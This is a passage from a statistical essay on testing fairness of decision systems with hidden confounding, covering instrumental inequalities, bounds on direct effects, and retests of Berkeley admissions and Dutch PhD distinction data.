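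However, a failure might only mean that the monotonicity assumption is false. For example, a woman might choose engineering precisely because it has few women, which would make her a contrarian. Passing is not reassuring either. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn economists who use the monotonic version not to treat a pass as validation, even with large data sets. They add that a pass is least informative when the instrument strongly affects the treatment. For example, if all men chose engineering and all women chose English, the conditions would hold automatically.

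### Protected attributes with three or more values

Race and religion usually have more than two recorded values. A fair system must still satisfy the instrumental inequalities, so a violation still counts against a system's fairness. But the inequalities are no longer sharp, because with a yes-or-no decision each one involves at most two groups, and records can be consistent with fairness for every pair of groups but not for all the groups together.

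Bonet gave an example with three groups and two departments. In one version of it, half of each group applies to each department, with these results:

| Group | Department 1 | Department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Admits all | Admits all |
| Group 2 | Rejects all | Admits all |
| Group 3 | Admits all | Rejects all |

No sum exceeds 1, because no department receives more than half of any group. Yet no fair model can produce these results. Department 1 admitted half of group 1 and rejected half of group 2, so if it ignores group membership, it would admit exactly half of each group. The half of group 1 that applied there must then be everyone in group 1 whom it would admit. Department 2 admitted everyone else in group 1, all of whom department 1 would reject, and everyone else in group 2, all of whom department 1 would admit. If department 2 also ignores group membership, it would therefore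 admit everyone, but it rejected half of group 3.

A fair system could explain the data on any two of the three groups. The explanation for groups 1 and 2 is that department 2 admits everybody, for groups 1 and 3 that department 1 admits everybody, and for groups 2 and 3 that the two departments always agree about whom to admit. These explanations contradict each other, but the contradiction appears only in data on all three groups.

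Bonet also found the missing condition. With the labels of the table, where "1, admitted" means that a person applied to department 1 and got in, it is

P(1, admitted | group 1) + P(2, admitted | group 1) + P(1, admitted | group 3) + P(2, rejected | group 3) + P(1, rejected | group 2) ≤ 2

This inequality follows from three statements about a person: at least one department would admit them; department 1 would admit them or department 2 would reject them; department 1 would reject them. Whatever the two departments would decide, exactly two of the statements are true, so the shares of people for whom each is true add up to 2. The group 1 terms cannot exceed the share for the first statement, the group 3 terms the share for the second, and the group 2 term the share for the third, so the terms can total at most 2. In the example, they total 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5, which violates the inequality.

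The extra condition can therefore reveal unfairness where the original inequalities always hold. With two groups, no test can detect unfairness in a department that attracts no more than half of each group, but adding a third group can make detection possible.

Song and colleagues give a complete test for any finite number of groups, departments and decisions. A pattern specifies, for each department, whether it would admit a person, would reject them or could do either. Anyone who fits the pattern will have a record of department and decision that matches it, wherever they apply. The share of people who fit the pattern therefore cannot exceed the share of matching records in any group. A fair model exists exactly when a single distribution of hypothetical decisions satisfies this limit for every pattern and every group. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear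 inequalities, can check this.

The length of the calculation grows in proportion to the number of groups but exponentially with the number of departments. For yes-or-no decisions and K departments, there are 3^K − 1 conditions per group. That makes 728 conditions for six departments and more than 10^48 for Berkeley's 101, far too many to list.

### Continuous mediators

A lender's decision may depend on a continuous mediator, such as an applicant's exact income or a finely graded credit score. If no single value has a probability above zero, the shares of men and women with any particular value are both zero, so the condition m + w > 1 can never hold. Pearl conjectured that the model places no restriction on the data when the mediator is continuous. Bonet sketched a proof for finitely many groups and outcomes, and Gunsilius (2018) proved the general case in *Testability of instrument validity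 under continuous endogenous variables*.

The proof depends on models in which changing anyone's group would also change their mediator value. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both sexes, and a lender approves every man and no woman. A graphically fair rule can produce this pattern, even though it looks like blatant discrimination. Let U be a hidden trait that is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. A man's score equals U, and a woman's score is U + ½, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The lender approves applicants whose score equals U, so the score and U together reveal the applicant's sex. Pearl credits this wrap-around construction to the statistician Steffen Lauritzen.

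The trick fails for departments once m + w exceeds 1, because some people must then choose the same department whether they are men or women. It always works for a continuous mediator, although the general construction is much more complicated. In the continuous case, therefore, no test can flag unfair systems more often than it is allowed to flag fair ones by mistake, even with infinite data.

Such a lender is implausible, and Gunsilius shows that fairly weak assumptions rule out models of this kind. If the mediator and the outcome respond to their causes continuously, or only in one direction, the data can in principle contradict the model again. But he expects practical tests based on these assumptions alone to have little power. Continuity is also a poor fit for yes-or-no decisions, because a lender with a cutoff switches abruptly from rejection to approval.

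An analyst could instead group the scores into a few bands and apply the ordinary inequalities to those. This has the same drawback as merging departments, because a lender who ignores sex could still violate the inequalities if the lender uses exact scores and men tend to score higher than women within a band.

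## Why several fairness notions share one test, and why passing it leaves fairness open

Without a hidden confounder, the graphical, interventional and counterfactual notions of fairness share one test, which is whether admission rates are equal within departments. Bhadane and colleagues proved that these notions also share a test when there is a hidden confounder.

With the confounder, the sets of fair models still nest:

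graphical = counterfactual ⊂ interventional

The coin-tossing departments still satisfy only the looser notion. But each of the three notions allows exactly the same observational distributions, namely those that satisfy the instrumental inequalities. The theorem covers two groups, yes-or-no decisions, and any finite number of departments, and it assumes that both sexes appear among the applicants.

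### Response types

To cover every possible hidden confounder and every form of the equations, the proof uses a method that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. Whatever a person's hidden traits are, they affect the records only by settling two things: which department the person would choose as a man and as a woman, and what each department would decide about the person as a man and as a woman. A complete set of answers is a response type. Here is one for a university with two departments:

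| | English | History |
|---|---|---|
| As a man | Admitted (applies here) | Rejected |
| As a woman | Admitted | Rejected (applies here) |

This person would apply to English and get in if he were a man, but would apply to history and be rejected if she were a woman. The records contain only the result for the person's actual sex. The other two cells can never appear in the records, because nobody of this type applies to history as a man or to English as a woman.

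With two departments, there are 4 ways to fill in the choices and 16 ways to fill in the decisions, so there are 64 types. For Berkeley's 101 departments, there are more than 10^64. Any model in the family, however complicated, gives the same results as a list of how common each type is. Each type is as common among men as among women, because the model assumes that sex is independent of the hidden traits.

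The fairness notions then become statements about these tables. Under graphical fairness and the counterfactual notion, every type that occurs must have two identical rows of decisions, as this one does. That leaves 16 of the 64 types. Interventional fairness allows the rows to differ, but in each column the number of people who would get in only as men must equal the number who would get in only as women.

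### One test for three notions

The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Every graphically fair model is also interventionally fair, so interventional fairness allows every distribution that graphical fairness allows.
2. Interventional fairness allows no distribution that violates the inequalities. The derivation from graphical fairness still works, because it depends only on how many people a department would admit. History may now admit different people as men than as women, provided it admits equally many.
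3. Every distribution that satisfies the inequalities comes from a graphically fair model. This is the sharpness result for two groups.

Failing the test counts against a university even under interventional fairness, the loosest of the three notions. Passing it is consistent even with graphical fairness.

Song and colleagues similarly found that five versions of the instrumental variable model are compatible with the same observed distributions, for any number of groups. Some versions require that the instrument never change any individual's outcome except through the treatment, while others require only that it leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

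The agreement between graphical and interventional fairness, however, breaks down with three groups. In Bonet's example, half of each group applied to each of two departments, and no graphically fair model could explain the results. An interventionally fair one can:

| Group | Half that applied to department 1 | Half that applied to department 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Only department 1 would admit them | Only department 2 would admit them |
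| Group 2 | Neither would admit them | Both would admit them |
| Group 3 | Both would admit them | Neither would admit them |

These decisions match Bonet's records, and each department would admit exactly half of every group. The admission rates under intervention are equal, so the controlled direct effect is zero for every pair of groups. The groups differ only in whether the two departments agree. They disagree about every applicant in group 1 and agree about every applicant in the other two groups.

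Pearl's original inequalities are a complete test of interventional fairness for any number of groups, as long as the decision is yes or no. For each group, the records give a range for what the admission rate could be if everyone had to apply to a given department. The inequalities hold exactly when these ranges all share a rate, and one can then assign decisions to the people who applied elsewhere so that every group has that rate. Bonet's extra condition matters only for a stricter notion of fairness. The choice of definition can therefore matter when the protected attribute is race or religion.

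### Bounds on the controlled direct effect

The same ranges show how large the direct effect could be. In the university example, department 1 lowers women's chances of admission by 20 percentage points but admits 60% of its applicants of each sex. Half of all men apply there, so 30% of all men apply and get in, 20% apply and are rejected, and 50% apply elsewhere. If every man had to apply to department 1, it would admit between 30% and 80% of them. The figures for women are the same, so the controlled direct effect lies between −50 and +50 percentage points. The true value is −20, but the records are equally consistent with no effect or with a large advantage for women.

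For any department d, the lower bound is the lowest possible rate for women minus the highest possible rate for men, and the upper bound is the reverse:

Lower bound: P(d, admitted | women) + P(d, rejected | men) − 1

Upper bound: 1 − P(d, rejected | women) − P(d, admitted | men)

Cai, Kuroki and colleagues derived these formulas in *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables* (2008). Three years earlier, Kaufman and colleagues had used linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible effects for particular data sets. Cai and colleagues solved the problem symbolically, which gave a formula for all data sets, and they found the simplicity of the answer "remarkable".

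If the department is fair under intervention, its effect is zero, so the bounds must include zero. Requiring the lower bound to be at most zero gives

P(d, admitted | women) + P(d, rejected | men) ≤ 1

and requiring the upper bound to be at least zero gives the same condition with the sexes swapped. These are the instrumental inequalities again. A department fails the test exactly when every possible value of its direct effect has the same sign.

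Researchers knew of this connection before 2025. Wang, Robins and Richardson (2017), in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, observed that with a randomized instrument, each violated inequality corresponds to a nonzero controlled direct effect, and they credited the point to Cai and colleagues and to a 2011 paper. Evans (2012), in *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs*, extended the bounds to many kinds of causal graphs. His bounds apply to any arrow between two variables that have no hidden common cause, and they include zero whenever the data meet his condition for leaving that arrow out. For the Berkeley model, Bhadane and colleagues added the proof that no stricter test exists for any of the three notions.

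Subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives the width of the interval:

2 − P(d | men) − P(d | women)

The width also equals the share of men who did not apply to the department plus the share of women who did not. The number of applicants the department admitted shifts the interval up or down but does not change its width.

Each person chooses one department, so with n departments the widths add up to 2n − 2. A response type includes 2n decisions, one for each sex in each department. The records can show at most two of them, the decision in the department the person would choose as a man and the decision in the department the person would choose as a woman. The other 2n − 2 stay unobserved however many applicants there are. Since the widths average 2 − 2/n, with two or more departments at least one interval is 100 percentage points wide or more. At Berkeley, with 101 departments, the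 average width is 198 points out of a possible 200.

If 95% of each sex applied to the same department, the interval for that department would be only 10 points wide. Records could then show that the department's admission rates were at least nearly fair, but they would contain almost no information about the other departments.

### An unfair twin for every fair university

An interval with any width contains values other than zero. If every value in it is possible, passing the test cannot establish that the effect is zero. We can show that every value is possible by building the unfair models directly.

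Suppose a university has two departments, English and history, and admits every applicant. Half of the men and half of the women apply to each. The simplest explanation is that both departments take anyone, in which case the university is fair under every notion. But suppose English would take any man, but only women who had studied literature, and history would take any man, but only women who had studied Latin. Half of the applicants have studied literature and the other half Latin. The women know the rules and apply accordingly, while the men choose at random. The records still show that everyone got in. But if everyone had to apply to the same department, whichever it was, it would admit all the men and half of the women, which is a direct effect of −50 points.

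The same construction works for any fair model with at least two departments. At least one department would not be chosen by some people if they were women, because two departments cannot both attract everyone. The construction changes only what that department would decide about those people if they were women. None of them would apply there as a woman, so no record changes.

A well-chosen change makes the altered model unfair. Suppose the department would reject all of those people as women in one version and admit all of them in another. If everyone had to apply there, the admission rate for women would differ between the two versions, so it could equal the rate for men in at most one. At least one version therefore violates interventional fairness, and with it graphical fairness and the counterfactual notion. Changing the department's decisions about a smaller share of these people, and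 likewise about people who would not choose it as men, can produce any value between the Cai bounds.

Every distribution that passes the test therefore has both a fair and an unfair explanation. In this family of models, the three recorded variables can be used to refute fairness but never to establish it, no matter how many applicants the records cover. Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable" when the data satisfy the inequalities. In a later paper, *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (2026), Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues propose tests with a separate "unidentifiable" outcome for questions where the two sets of distributions overlap. For the direct effect under hidden confounding, the overlap contains every distribution that a fair model can produce.

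Observational data can settle interventional fairness when a university has only one department. Everyone applies there, so the interval has zero width and the difference in admission rates is the direct effect. Even then, equal rates would not establish counterfactual fairness, because the department might be deciding by coin toss.

The unfair twin does not depend on effects cancelling exactly. English could turn away all the women without literature, half of them, or one in a hundred, and the records would be the same each time. Researchers often assume that exact cancellations do not occur, an assumption known as faithfulness. Without a hidden confounder, that assumption might justify dismissing the coin-tossing departments as a freak case, but it does not rule out the unfair twin.

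The twin is possible even if the committee can't know what applicants are thinking, because the committee only needs to treat women differently according to some trait that also influences where they apply. Women who know that a department holds them to a higher standard have good reason to apply elsewhere unless they meet it, so the discrimination itself can keep evidence of it out of the records.

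### Judging only the people who applied

If a department had to answer only for how it treats its applicants, the English department in the example would not have to answer for any of the women it kept from applying. A department might still object to being judged on what it would have done with people who never applied, and the objection has some appeal, since no committee ever considered them.

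Even if we accept the objection, it does not make fairness provable. Kusner and colleagues gave a definition that fits the narrower standard, the path-dependent version of their counterfactual fairness. For Berkeley, it considers the people of sex s who actually applied to department d and compares their admission rate with the rate they would have had in the same department as the other sex, s′:

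P( A(s′, d) = 1 | D = d, S = s ) = P( A(s, d) = 1 | D = d, S = s )

The right-hand side is in the records. The left-hand side for women is the rate at which English, say, would have admitted its female applicants had they been men. Some of those women might have applied to history instead if they had been men, in which case the records don't show how English would have treated them.

At the university that admits everyone, all the people who would choose English as women might choose history as men, and vice versa. Each department might admit its female applicants only as women and its male applicants only as men. Everyone would get in, yet every applicant would have been rejected by the department that admitted them had their sex been different. This university even satisfies interventional fairness, because each department would admit half of all people if they were men and the other half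 if they were women. The narrower standard is therefore not simply weaker, because a university with no controlled direct effect anywhere can still fail it.

The example is extreme, but a milder version is possible whenever applicants are spread over at least two departments. Some department then has applicants of one sex but not everyone of the other sex applies to it. The records are therefore compatible with a model in which some of its applicants would have applied elsewhere had their sex been different. Under that model, the records don't determine how the department would have treated those people if they had applied there as the other sex.

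Assuming that sex influenced nobody's choice of department would close this gap. The men and women in each department would then be the same mix of people, and the difference in their admission rates would be the average effect of sex on the actual applicants. Berkeley's records rule out this assumption. In the data for the six largest departments, 31% of the men but only 6% of the women applied to department A, so in this model at least a quarter of people would apply there as men but not as women.

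The narrower standard leads to the same test. Bhadane and colleagues prove this by replacing the committee's rule with one that ignores sex. For each applicant, the new rule in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to treat the file as a man's or a woman's. If the original system satisfies the path-dependent definition, the applicants to each department would have had the same admission rate whether treated as men or as women, so the recorded rates stay the same under the new rule. The new model is graphically fair and has the same observational distribution as the original, so that distribution must satisfy the instrumental inequalities. Conversely, every graphically fair model satisfies the path-dependent definition, so the definition allows every distribution that meets the inequalities.

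The coin-tossing departments satisfy the definition because it compares rates among similar applicants, not the two decisions about each individual. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two decisions to be identical, but they preferred the looser one, partly because they thought it unclear whether adding independent randomness to a decision would be unfair.

### The natural direct effect

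A test based on the natural direct effect is weaker because this effect is an average over departments. The effect leaves applicants in the departments they chose. As *Sharp nonparametric bounds for decomposition effects with two binary mediators* (2021) points out, it also has the advantage that it and the corresponding indirect effect add up to the total effect of sex on admission. The controlled direct effect does not divide the total this way.

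With a hidden confounder, the records give only bounds on the natural direct effect. These bounds can exclude zero, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes, so they can be used to test whether the effect is zero. Bhadane and colleagues compared this test with the instrumental inequalities for two departments, using bounds that Kaufman and colleagues published in 2005. Any data set that satisfies the inequalities also passes the test, but some data sets that pass the test violate the inequalities.

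Here is an example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 540 | 900 | 405 |
| Small | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The large department admitted 54% of all men and rejected 49.5% of all women. These figures add up to 103.5%, which violates the inequality. If everyone had to apply there, women's admission rate would be at least 3.5 points lower than men's.

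Suppose the departments treated the men as women. The large department would admit at most 505 of 1,000 people if it treated them as women, counting the 405 women it did admit and the 100 who applied elsewhere. At least 35 of its 540 successful men would therefore lose their places. But the small department rejected 50 men, and it might have admitted all of them if it had treated them as women. The net effect on men's admissions could be anything up to a gain of 15, so zero is possible. The same calculation for women treated as men also allows a net effect of zero.

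With two departments, a test of the natural direct effect can detect discrimination only if the violation in one department is larger than the most the other could offset. Here the violation is 35 people in a thousand and the possible offset is 50, so testing only the natural direct effect would miss discrimination that the records prove. A university could cite the favorable treatment in its small department as a defense, but that treatment would do little for the women whom the large department rejected.

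### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

The original counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues gives a very different test, because it counts the effect through department choice as well as the direct effect. For example, it compares the admission rate of women who applied to history with the rate the same women would have had if they had been men and had applied to the departments they would then have chosen.

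If women in every department have the same rate they would have had as men, then women as a whole do too. Sex is independent of the hidden traits, so the rate all women would have had as men is the rate men actually had. Counterfactual fairness therefore implies demographic parity. Bhadane and colleagues show that this holds with or without a hidden confounder between department and decision.

The gap between Berkeley's overall admission rates for men and women violates demographic parity, so the 1973 records are strong evidence against counterfactual fairness in this sense. Hidden preparation cannot explain the gap, because in this model men and women are equally well prepared overall. But the result does not show whether the committees discriminated, because the gap could come entirely from which departments women applied to.

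Researchers have disputed whether demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are "basically equivalent", because one can trivially modify any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to satisfy counterfactual fairness as well. Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, rejects this. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) writes that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, an adversary can pick a world that explains the data but in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

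Silva is right about what records can establish. An algorithm that could be modified to make it fair was not necessarily fair before the modification. For example, the university with the hidden 20-point penalty satisfies demographic parity, but its applicants' chances of admission still depend on their sex. The women in department 1 are all well prepared and have a 60% chance of admission. As men, they would have picked a department at random, with an 80% chance in department 1 and a 30% chance in department 2, or 55% on average. The women in department 2 have a 30% chance, and as men they would have had a 35% chance. Being women raises the chance of admission by five points for half of them and lowers it by five points for the other half, so the overall rates for women and men are equal.

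## What the test finds on real records of decisions

The instrumental inequalities apply to exact probabilities, but records contain only counts. If a department's sum comes out at 1.02, chance alone may have pushed it above the limit of 1. A test has to allow for this sampling error, and can do so with either a frequentist or a Bayesian method.

### Testing the inequalities on a sample

Wang, Robins and Richardson, in *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model*, turn each inequality into a comparison of two proportions. One of the inequalities for history is

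P(history, admitted | women) + P(history, rejected | men) ≤ 1

Moving the second term to the right gives

P(history, admitted | women) ≤ 1 − P(history, rejected | men)

Each applicant gets a score that is used only to test the inequality. A woman scores 1 if she applied to history and was admitted, and 0 otherwise. A man scores 0 if he applied to history and was rejected, and 1 otherwise. The inequality holds exactly when women's average score is no higher than men's. Any standard one-sided test for two proportions can check this, such as a t-test for large samples or an exact test for small ones.

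If women's average is significantly higher, we also learn that the unfairness favors women, meaning that the history department would admit more applicants if it treated them all as women than if it treated them all as men. An earlier test by Ramsahai and Lauritzen checks all the inequalities jointly, so a rejection does not show which department is unfair or whom the unfairness favors.

Six departments have 12 inequalities, and testing all 12 raises the risk of a false alarm. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by 12. Wang and colleagues show that dividing by two is enough for two departments, and Bhadane and colleagues note that the same holds for more. This works because the sums for all the inequalities add up to 2, so at most two of them can equal the limit of 1. In large samples, only a sum at the limit carries a real risk of a false alarm.

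For their own analysis, Bhadane and colleagues chose a Bayesian procedure, which they can easily extend to other conditions on the observational distribution. With six departments there are 24 combinations of sex, department and decision, so a distribution is a list of 24 probabilities that add up to 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a flat Dirichlet prior, which treats all such lists as equally likely.
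2. Update the prior with the recorded counts. The resulting posterior gives most of its weight to lists close to the recorded proportions.
3. Draw a million lists at random from the posterior and check whether each one satisfies the inequalities.
4. Use the share of draws that do as an estimate of the posterior probability that the true distribution satisfies them.

### The Berkeley retest

The data come with the statistical programming language R, whose documentation page *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes them as counts for the 4,526 people who applied to the six largest departments in 1973. When Bhadane and colleagues ran their procedure on these counts, none of the million draws violated an inequality. Their confidence interval for the posterior probability of satisfying the inequalities runs from 1 − 3.69 × 10⁻⁶ to 1. They conclude that Berkeley's fairness is "undecidable"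 because both fair and unfair universities can produce distributions that satisfy the inequalities.

The Berkeley figure of 1 − 3.69 × 10⁻⁶ is a lower limit on the probability that the inequalities hold, not the probability that Berkeley was fair. It follows from finding no violations in a million draws. If an average of 3.69 in every million draws violated an inequality, a million draws would still contain no violations 2.5% of the time, which is the cutoff for a 95% confidence interval. Any data set with no violations in a million draws gives the same limit, and ten million draws without a violation would bring it ten times closer to 1.

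Bhadane and colleagues also varied the Dirichlet prior's parameter α from 0.01 to 100,000, and the limit stayed the same. The parameter works like adding α imaginary applicants to each of the 24 combinations. At α = 100,000, there are 2.4 million imaginary applicants, spread evenly, and only 4,526 real ones, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Even before any data are included, the probability of a violation under the flat prior is only about 17 in a million. The result is stable because a violation requires applicants to be concentrated in one department, and very few of the possible distributions over six departments are like that.

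### A p-value of zero

Bhadane and colleagues also ran a version of the frequentist test and reported a p-value of 0, which means the value was too small for the software to represent (below 5 × 10⁻³²⁴). A p-value that small is normally overwhelming evidence against the null hypothesis, so a reader might take it as proof that Berkeley discriminated.

The p-value comes from a chi-square test of whether men and women have equal average scores. Equal averages correspond to a sum of exactly 1, the largest sum a fair university can produce. The test rejects equality because all the sums are far below 1, which is evidence against a violation. The counts show that women's average scores are between 0.74 and 0.91 lower than men's in all 12 comparisons, whereas a violation would require them to be higher. A one-sided test for violations would have a p-value close to 1.

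Bhadane and colleagues checked the direction of the differences first and correctly concluded that the data do not reject the inequalities. Anyone who copies the p-value without the direction will reach the opposite conclusion.

### No pattern of admissions could have failed

A department can violate an inequality only if its share of all male applicants and its share of all female applicants add up to more than 1. The counts in the R Project's file are enough to check this. The table shows them as shares of the 2,691 men and 1,835 women who applied to the six departments. It also gives the larger of each department's two sums and the bounds on its controlled direct effect, where positive numbers favor women.

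| Department | Share of men applying | Share of women applying | Combined share | Larger sum | Bounds on the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7% | 5.9% | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.84 to +0.80 |
| B | 20.8% | 1.4% | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.91 to +0.86 |
| C | 12.1% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.81 to +0.74 |
| D | 15.5% | 20.4% | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.82 to +0.82 |
| E | 7.1% | 21.4% | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.90 to +0.82 |
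| F | 13.9% | 18.6% | 0.32 | 0.18 | −0.86 to +0.82 |

Department C has the largest combined share, at 0.44. Even if it had admitted every man who applied and rejected every woman, its sum would have been 0.44, less than half of what a violation requires. The sums for the other five departments would also have been too low, so Berkeley would have passed the test whatever its committees decided.

Sampling error makes no practical difference. The standard error of department C's combined share is about 0.013, so the threshold of 1 is more than 40 standard errors away. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, a million posterior draws would still contain no violations, and the published interval would be the same.

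Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. On the Berkeley data, this test's power to detect discrimination, however strong, was effectively zero, and anyone could have calculated this from the application figures before any committee met. The strong evidence that the data satisfy the inequalities therefore reflects only where people applied, not how the committees treated them.

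Including the other departments would not help. None of them had more applicants than department E, the smallest of the six, which had 584. Even if all 584 were women, they would be less than 14% of the 4,321 women who applied to Berkeley that year. The six departments' shares also shrink when calculated over the whole campus, and department C's combined share drops to 0.18.

The records place only loose limits on the direct effect in Department A, for example. The department admitted 19% of all the men in the data and rejected 12%, while the remaining 69% applied elsewhere. If every man had been made to apply there, it would have admitted between 19% and 88% of them. It admitted 5% of all the women and rejected 1%, so the range for women is 5% to 99%. The direct effect could therefore be anything from −0.84 to +0.80.

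Assuming no hidden confounder, a chi-square test of whether admission is independent of sex within the same six departments rejects fairness, with a p-value of about 0.003. The pooled results for the whole campus also rejected it. Almost all of the evidence within departments comes from department A's 20-point gap in women's favor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100,000. Allowing for hidden confounding changes the verdict from unfair to undecidable.

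### Doctoral distinctions in the Netherlands

Bhadane and colleagues found the same change of verdict in a second data set, where the gap disadvantages women. In *Gender inequality in cum laude distinctions for PhD students*, Bol (2023) studied 5,239 people who received doctorates from a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. About 5% of dissertations there receive the distinction. The main advisor starts the procedure, a committee of five to seven scholars must agree unanimously, and two outside referees must confirm that the work is in the top 5%. Students have no influence on the process, and most who don't receive the distinction never learn whether anyone nominated them.

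The distinction went to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Bol checked whether this was another case of Simpson's paradox, with women tending to work in fields that rarely award it, and found that it was not. Medicine had the lowest rate, at 3.6%, and the social sciences had the highest, at 9.2%, but women were the majority in both. The gap appeared in all six fields and was about the same size among students who had the same advisor.

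If no hidden trait influences both the choice of field and the award, a gap within fields is evidence of a direct effect. Under that assumption, Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the process was unfair. They then allowed for such a trait and ran their Bayesian procedure on sex, field and award. None of the million draws violated an inequality, so the interval was the same as Berkeley's, and the test could not determine whether the process was fair.

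These data had no realistic chance of failing the test either. Distinctions are rare, which makes a violation even harder to produce than at Berkeley. Only 6.57% of all men received a distinction across all fields, so men with distinctions can add at most 6.57% to the sum for any one field. For that sum to exceed 1, more than 93% of all women would have to be in that field and go without a distinction. With the sexes swapped, more than 96% of all men would have to be in one field. Students are not that concentrated at a university that covers everything from medicine to law.

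A fair process could explain the gap. Suppose each field would give the distinction to a few people with a special talent for that field, whether men or women, and that these are different people in each field. If men tend to choose the field they have a talent for, while women choose for other reasons, men will receive more distinctions in every field.

This explanation requires men to be better matched to their subjects even among students of the same advisor, who usually work on similar subjects. Talent for a field does not by itself explain another of Bol's findings, that the gap between men and women varied with the makeup of the committee. When all the committee members were men, 9.1% of men and 3.3% of women with the same advisor received the distinction, but the gap disappeared when at least a quarter of the members were women. However, advisors help to choose the committees, and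 they may choose differently for their strongest students.

The three-variable test uses none of this. Bhadane and colleagues state that their conclusion applies to an analysis of only sex, field and award, so other evidence may still make one answer much more likely than the other.

Bol thinks the results strongly suggest a biased perception of excellence but does not claim to have proved it, since men might have written more of the very best dissertations. Adjusting for publications and citations would not settle this, in Bol's view, because gender bias affects those measures too. Van den Besselaar and Mom (2024), in *Is there gender bias in awarding cum laude for the PhD thesis?*, made such an adjustment for dissertations at a major Dutch research university, using bibliometric data to measure quality. They found that women still had a substantially lower chance of a distinction than men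 whose work was of the same measured quality. If citations undervalue women's work, a woman with the same record as a man has probably written the better dissertation, so the adjusted gap would understate the unfairness. The finding makes a fair explanation less likely, but the men's dissertations might still have been better in some way that bibliometric data miss.

### Data that fail the test

The inequalities can fail on real data, especially when the mediator has only two values. The combined shares of the two values add up to 2, so at least one is always 1 or more. Wang and colleagues give an example from labor economics, where economists have used growing up near a four-year college as an instrument to estimate how education affects earnings. This assumes that living near a college affects earnings only through education, much as sex affects admission to a fair university only through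 the choice of department.

The data cover 3,010 young men in the United States. The mediator is whether a man had any education after high school, and the outcome is whether his wage was above the median. Because the assumption is more believable among similar men, Wang and colleagues divided them into subgroups and tested whether the inequalities held in all of them:

| Subgroups defined by | Number of subgroups | Smallest p-value |
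|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 24 | 0.010 |
| Experience and race | 47 | 0.132 |
| Experience, race and region | 819 | 1.000 |

With experience alone, the test rejects the assumption. Either living near a college raises earnings in some other way, perhaps because the local schools are better, or men who grow up near colleges differ in unrecorded ways, such as motivation.

The high p-values for the finer subgroups have two possible explanations. Taking race and region into account may have removed the problem, or the test may have had too little data to detect it, since the 819 subgroups contain fewer than four men each on average. Wang and colleagues also warn against testing subgroups separately and declaring the instrument valid in those that pass. For example, a university could not cite a pass among applicants with high grades as evidence that it treats those applicants fairly.

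### Tests with three outcomes

An ordinary test has two outcomes, "reject" and "do not reject". "Do not reject" can mean that the null hypothesis is true, that there are too few data to determine whether it is true, or that no amount of this kind of data would be enough. In 2026, Bhadane and colleagues proposed a third outcome, "unidentifiable", for the last case. "Do not reject" is then correct only for distributions that must come from a model satisfying the null hypothesis, and "reject" only for those that must come from a model violating it.

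They work through a medical example, in which the question is whether a treatment is at least as effective as some threshold. The same method applies to admissions. Take the earlier example in which 30% of women apply to history and a third of those get in. If every woman had to apply, the admission rate could be anything from 10% to 80%. Let the null hypothesis be that it would be at least 40%, which these records can never settle. The method combines two ordinary tests, here each at the 2.5% level:

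1. Check whether history rejected significantly more than 60% of all women. If so, it could not admit 40% even if it accepted everyone who applied elsewhere, and the outcome is "reject".
2. If not, check whether history admitted significantly fewer than 40% of all women. If so, the outcome is "unidentifiable". Otherwise it is "do not reject".

Suppose the records cover ten women, of whom three applied to history and one got in. If history had admitted 40% of all women, a sample of ten would include at most one woman admitted to history 4.6% of the time. That is not rare enough to be significant, so the outcome is "do not reject". With 100 women, of whom history admitted ten, the 40% figure is no longer credible, and the outcome becomes "unidentifiable", as it still is with a million women.

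A conclusion of "unidentifiable" therefore requires evidence. It means that more records of the same kind will not help the auditor, whereas a "do not reject" result based on ten women might change with more records.

Bhadane and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, which puts confidence intervals around the bounds and returns "unidentifiable" whenever the threshold lies between their outer limits. The simpler method doesn't distinguish between having too little data and having data that couldn't settle the question at any sample size. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the history department would admit at least 5% of women. This is certainly true, because the women it admitted from its own applicants made up 10% of all women. With only ten women, however, the confidence interval extends below 5% and the simpler method returns "unidentifiable", although data on 1,000 women would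 settle the question. The two-test method returns "do not reject", which is correct here but was wrong for the 40% threshold. Some result has to be the default when data are scarce, and the order and direction of the two tests determine which.

The method has two kinds of guarantee. The first is consistency, which means that the probability of the correct outcome approaches 1 as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution is, but it doesn't establish how large the sample must be. The second, stronger guarantee limits the worst-case probability of a particular error in large samples, across all distributions where it would be an error. In the history example, this covers rejecting the null hypothesis when it is certainly true or when the question is undecidable, and answering "unidentifiable" when the null hypothesis is certainly true. It does not cover a mistaken "do not reject", which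 is the error in the sample of ten women.

No test can limit every error in this example. A rejected share of exactly 60% leaves the question undecidable, while a share of 60.0001% proves the null hypothesis false. Telling these apart takes an enormous sample, and for any sample size, some shares are too close to 60% to distinguish from it. A worst-case limit is possible only for a set of distributions that includes its own boundary. Bhadane and colleagues prove that whenever a three-outcome test with the desired limits exists, one can build it by running two ordinary tests in sequence on the same data.

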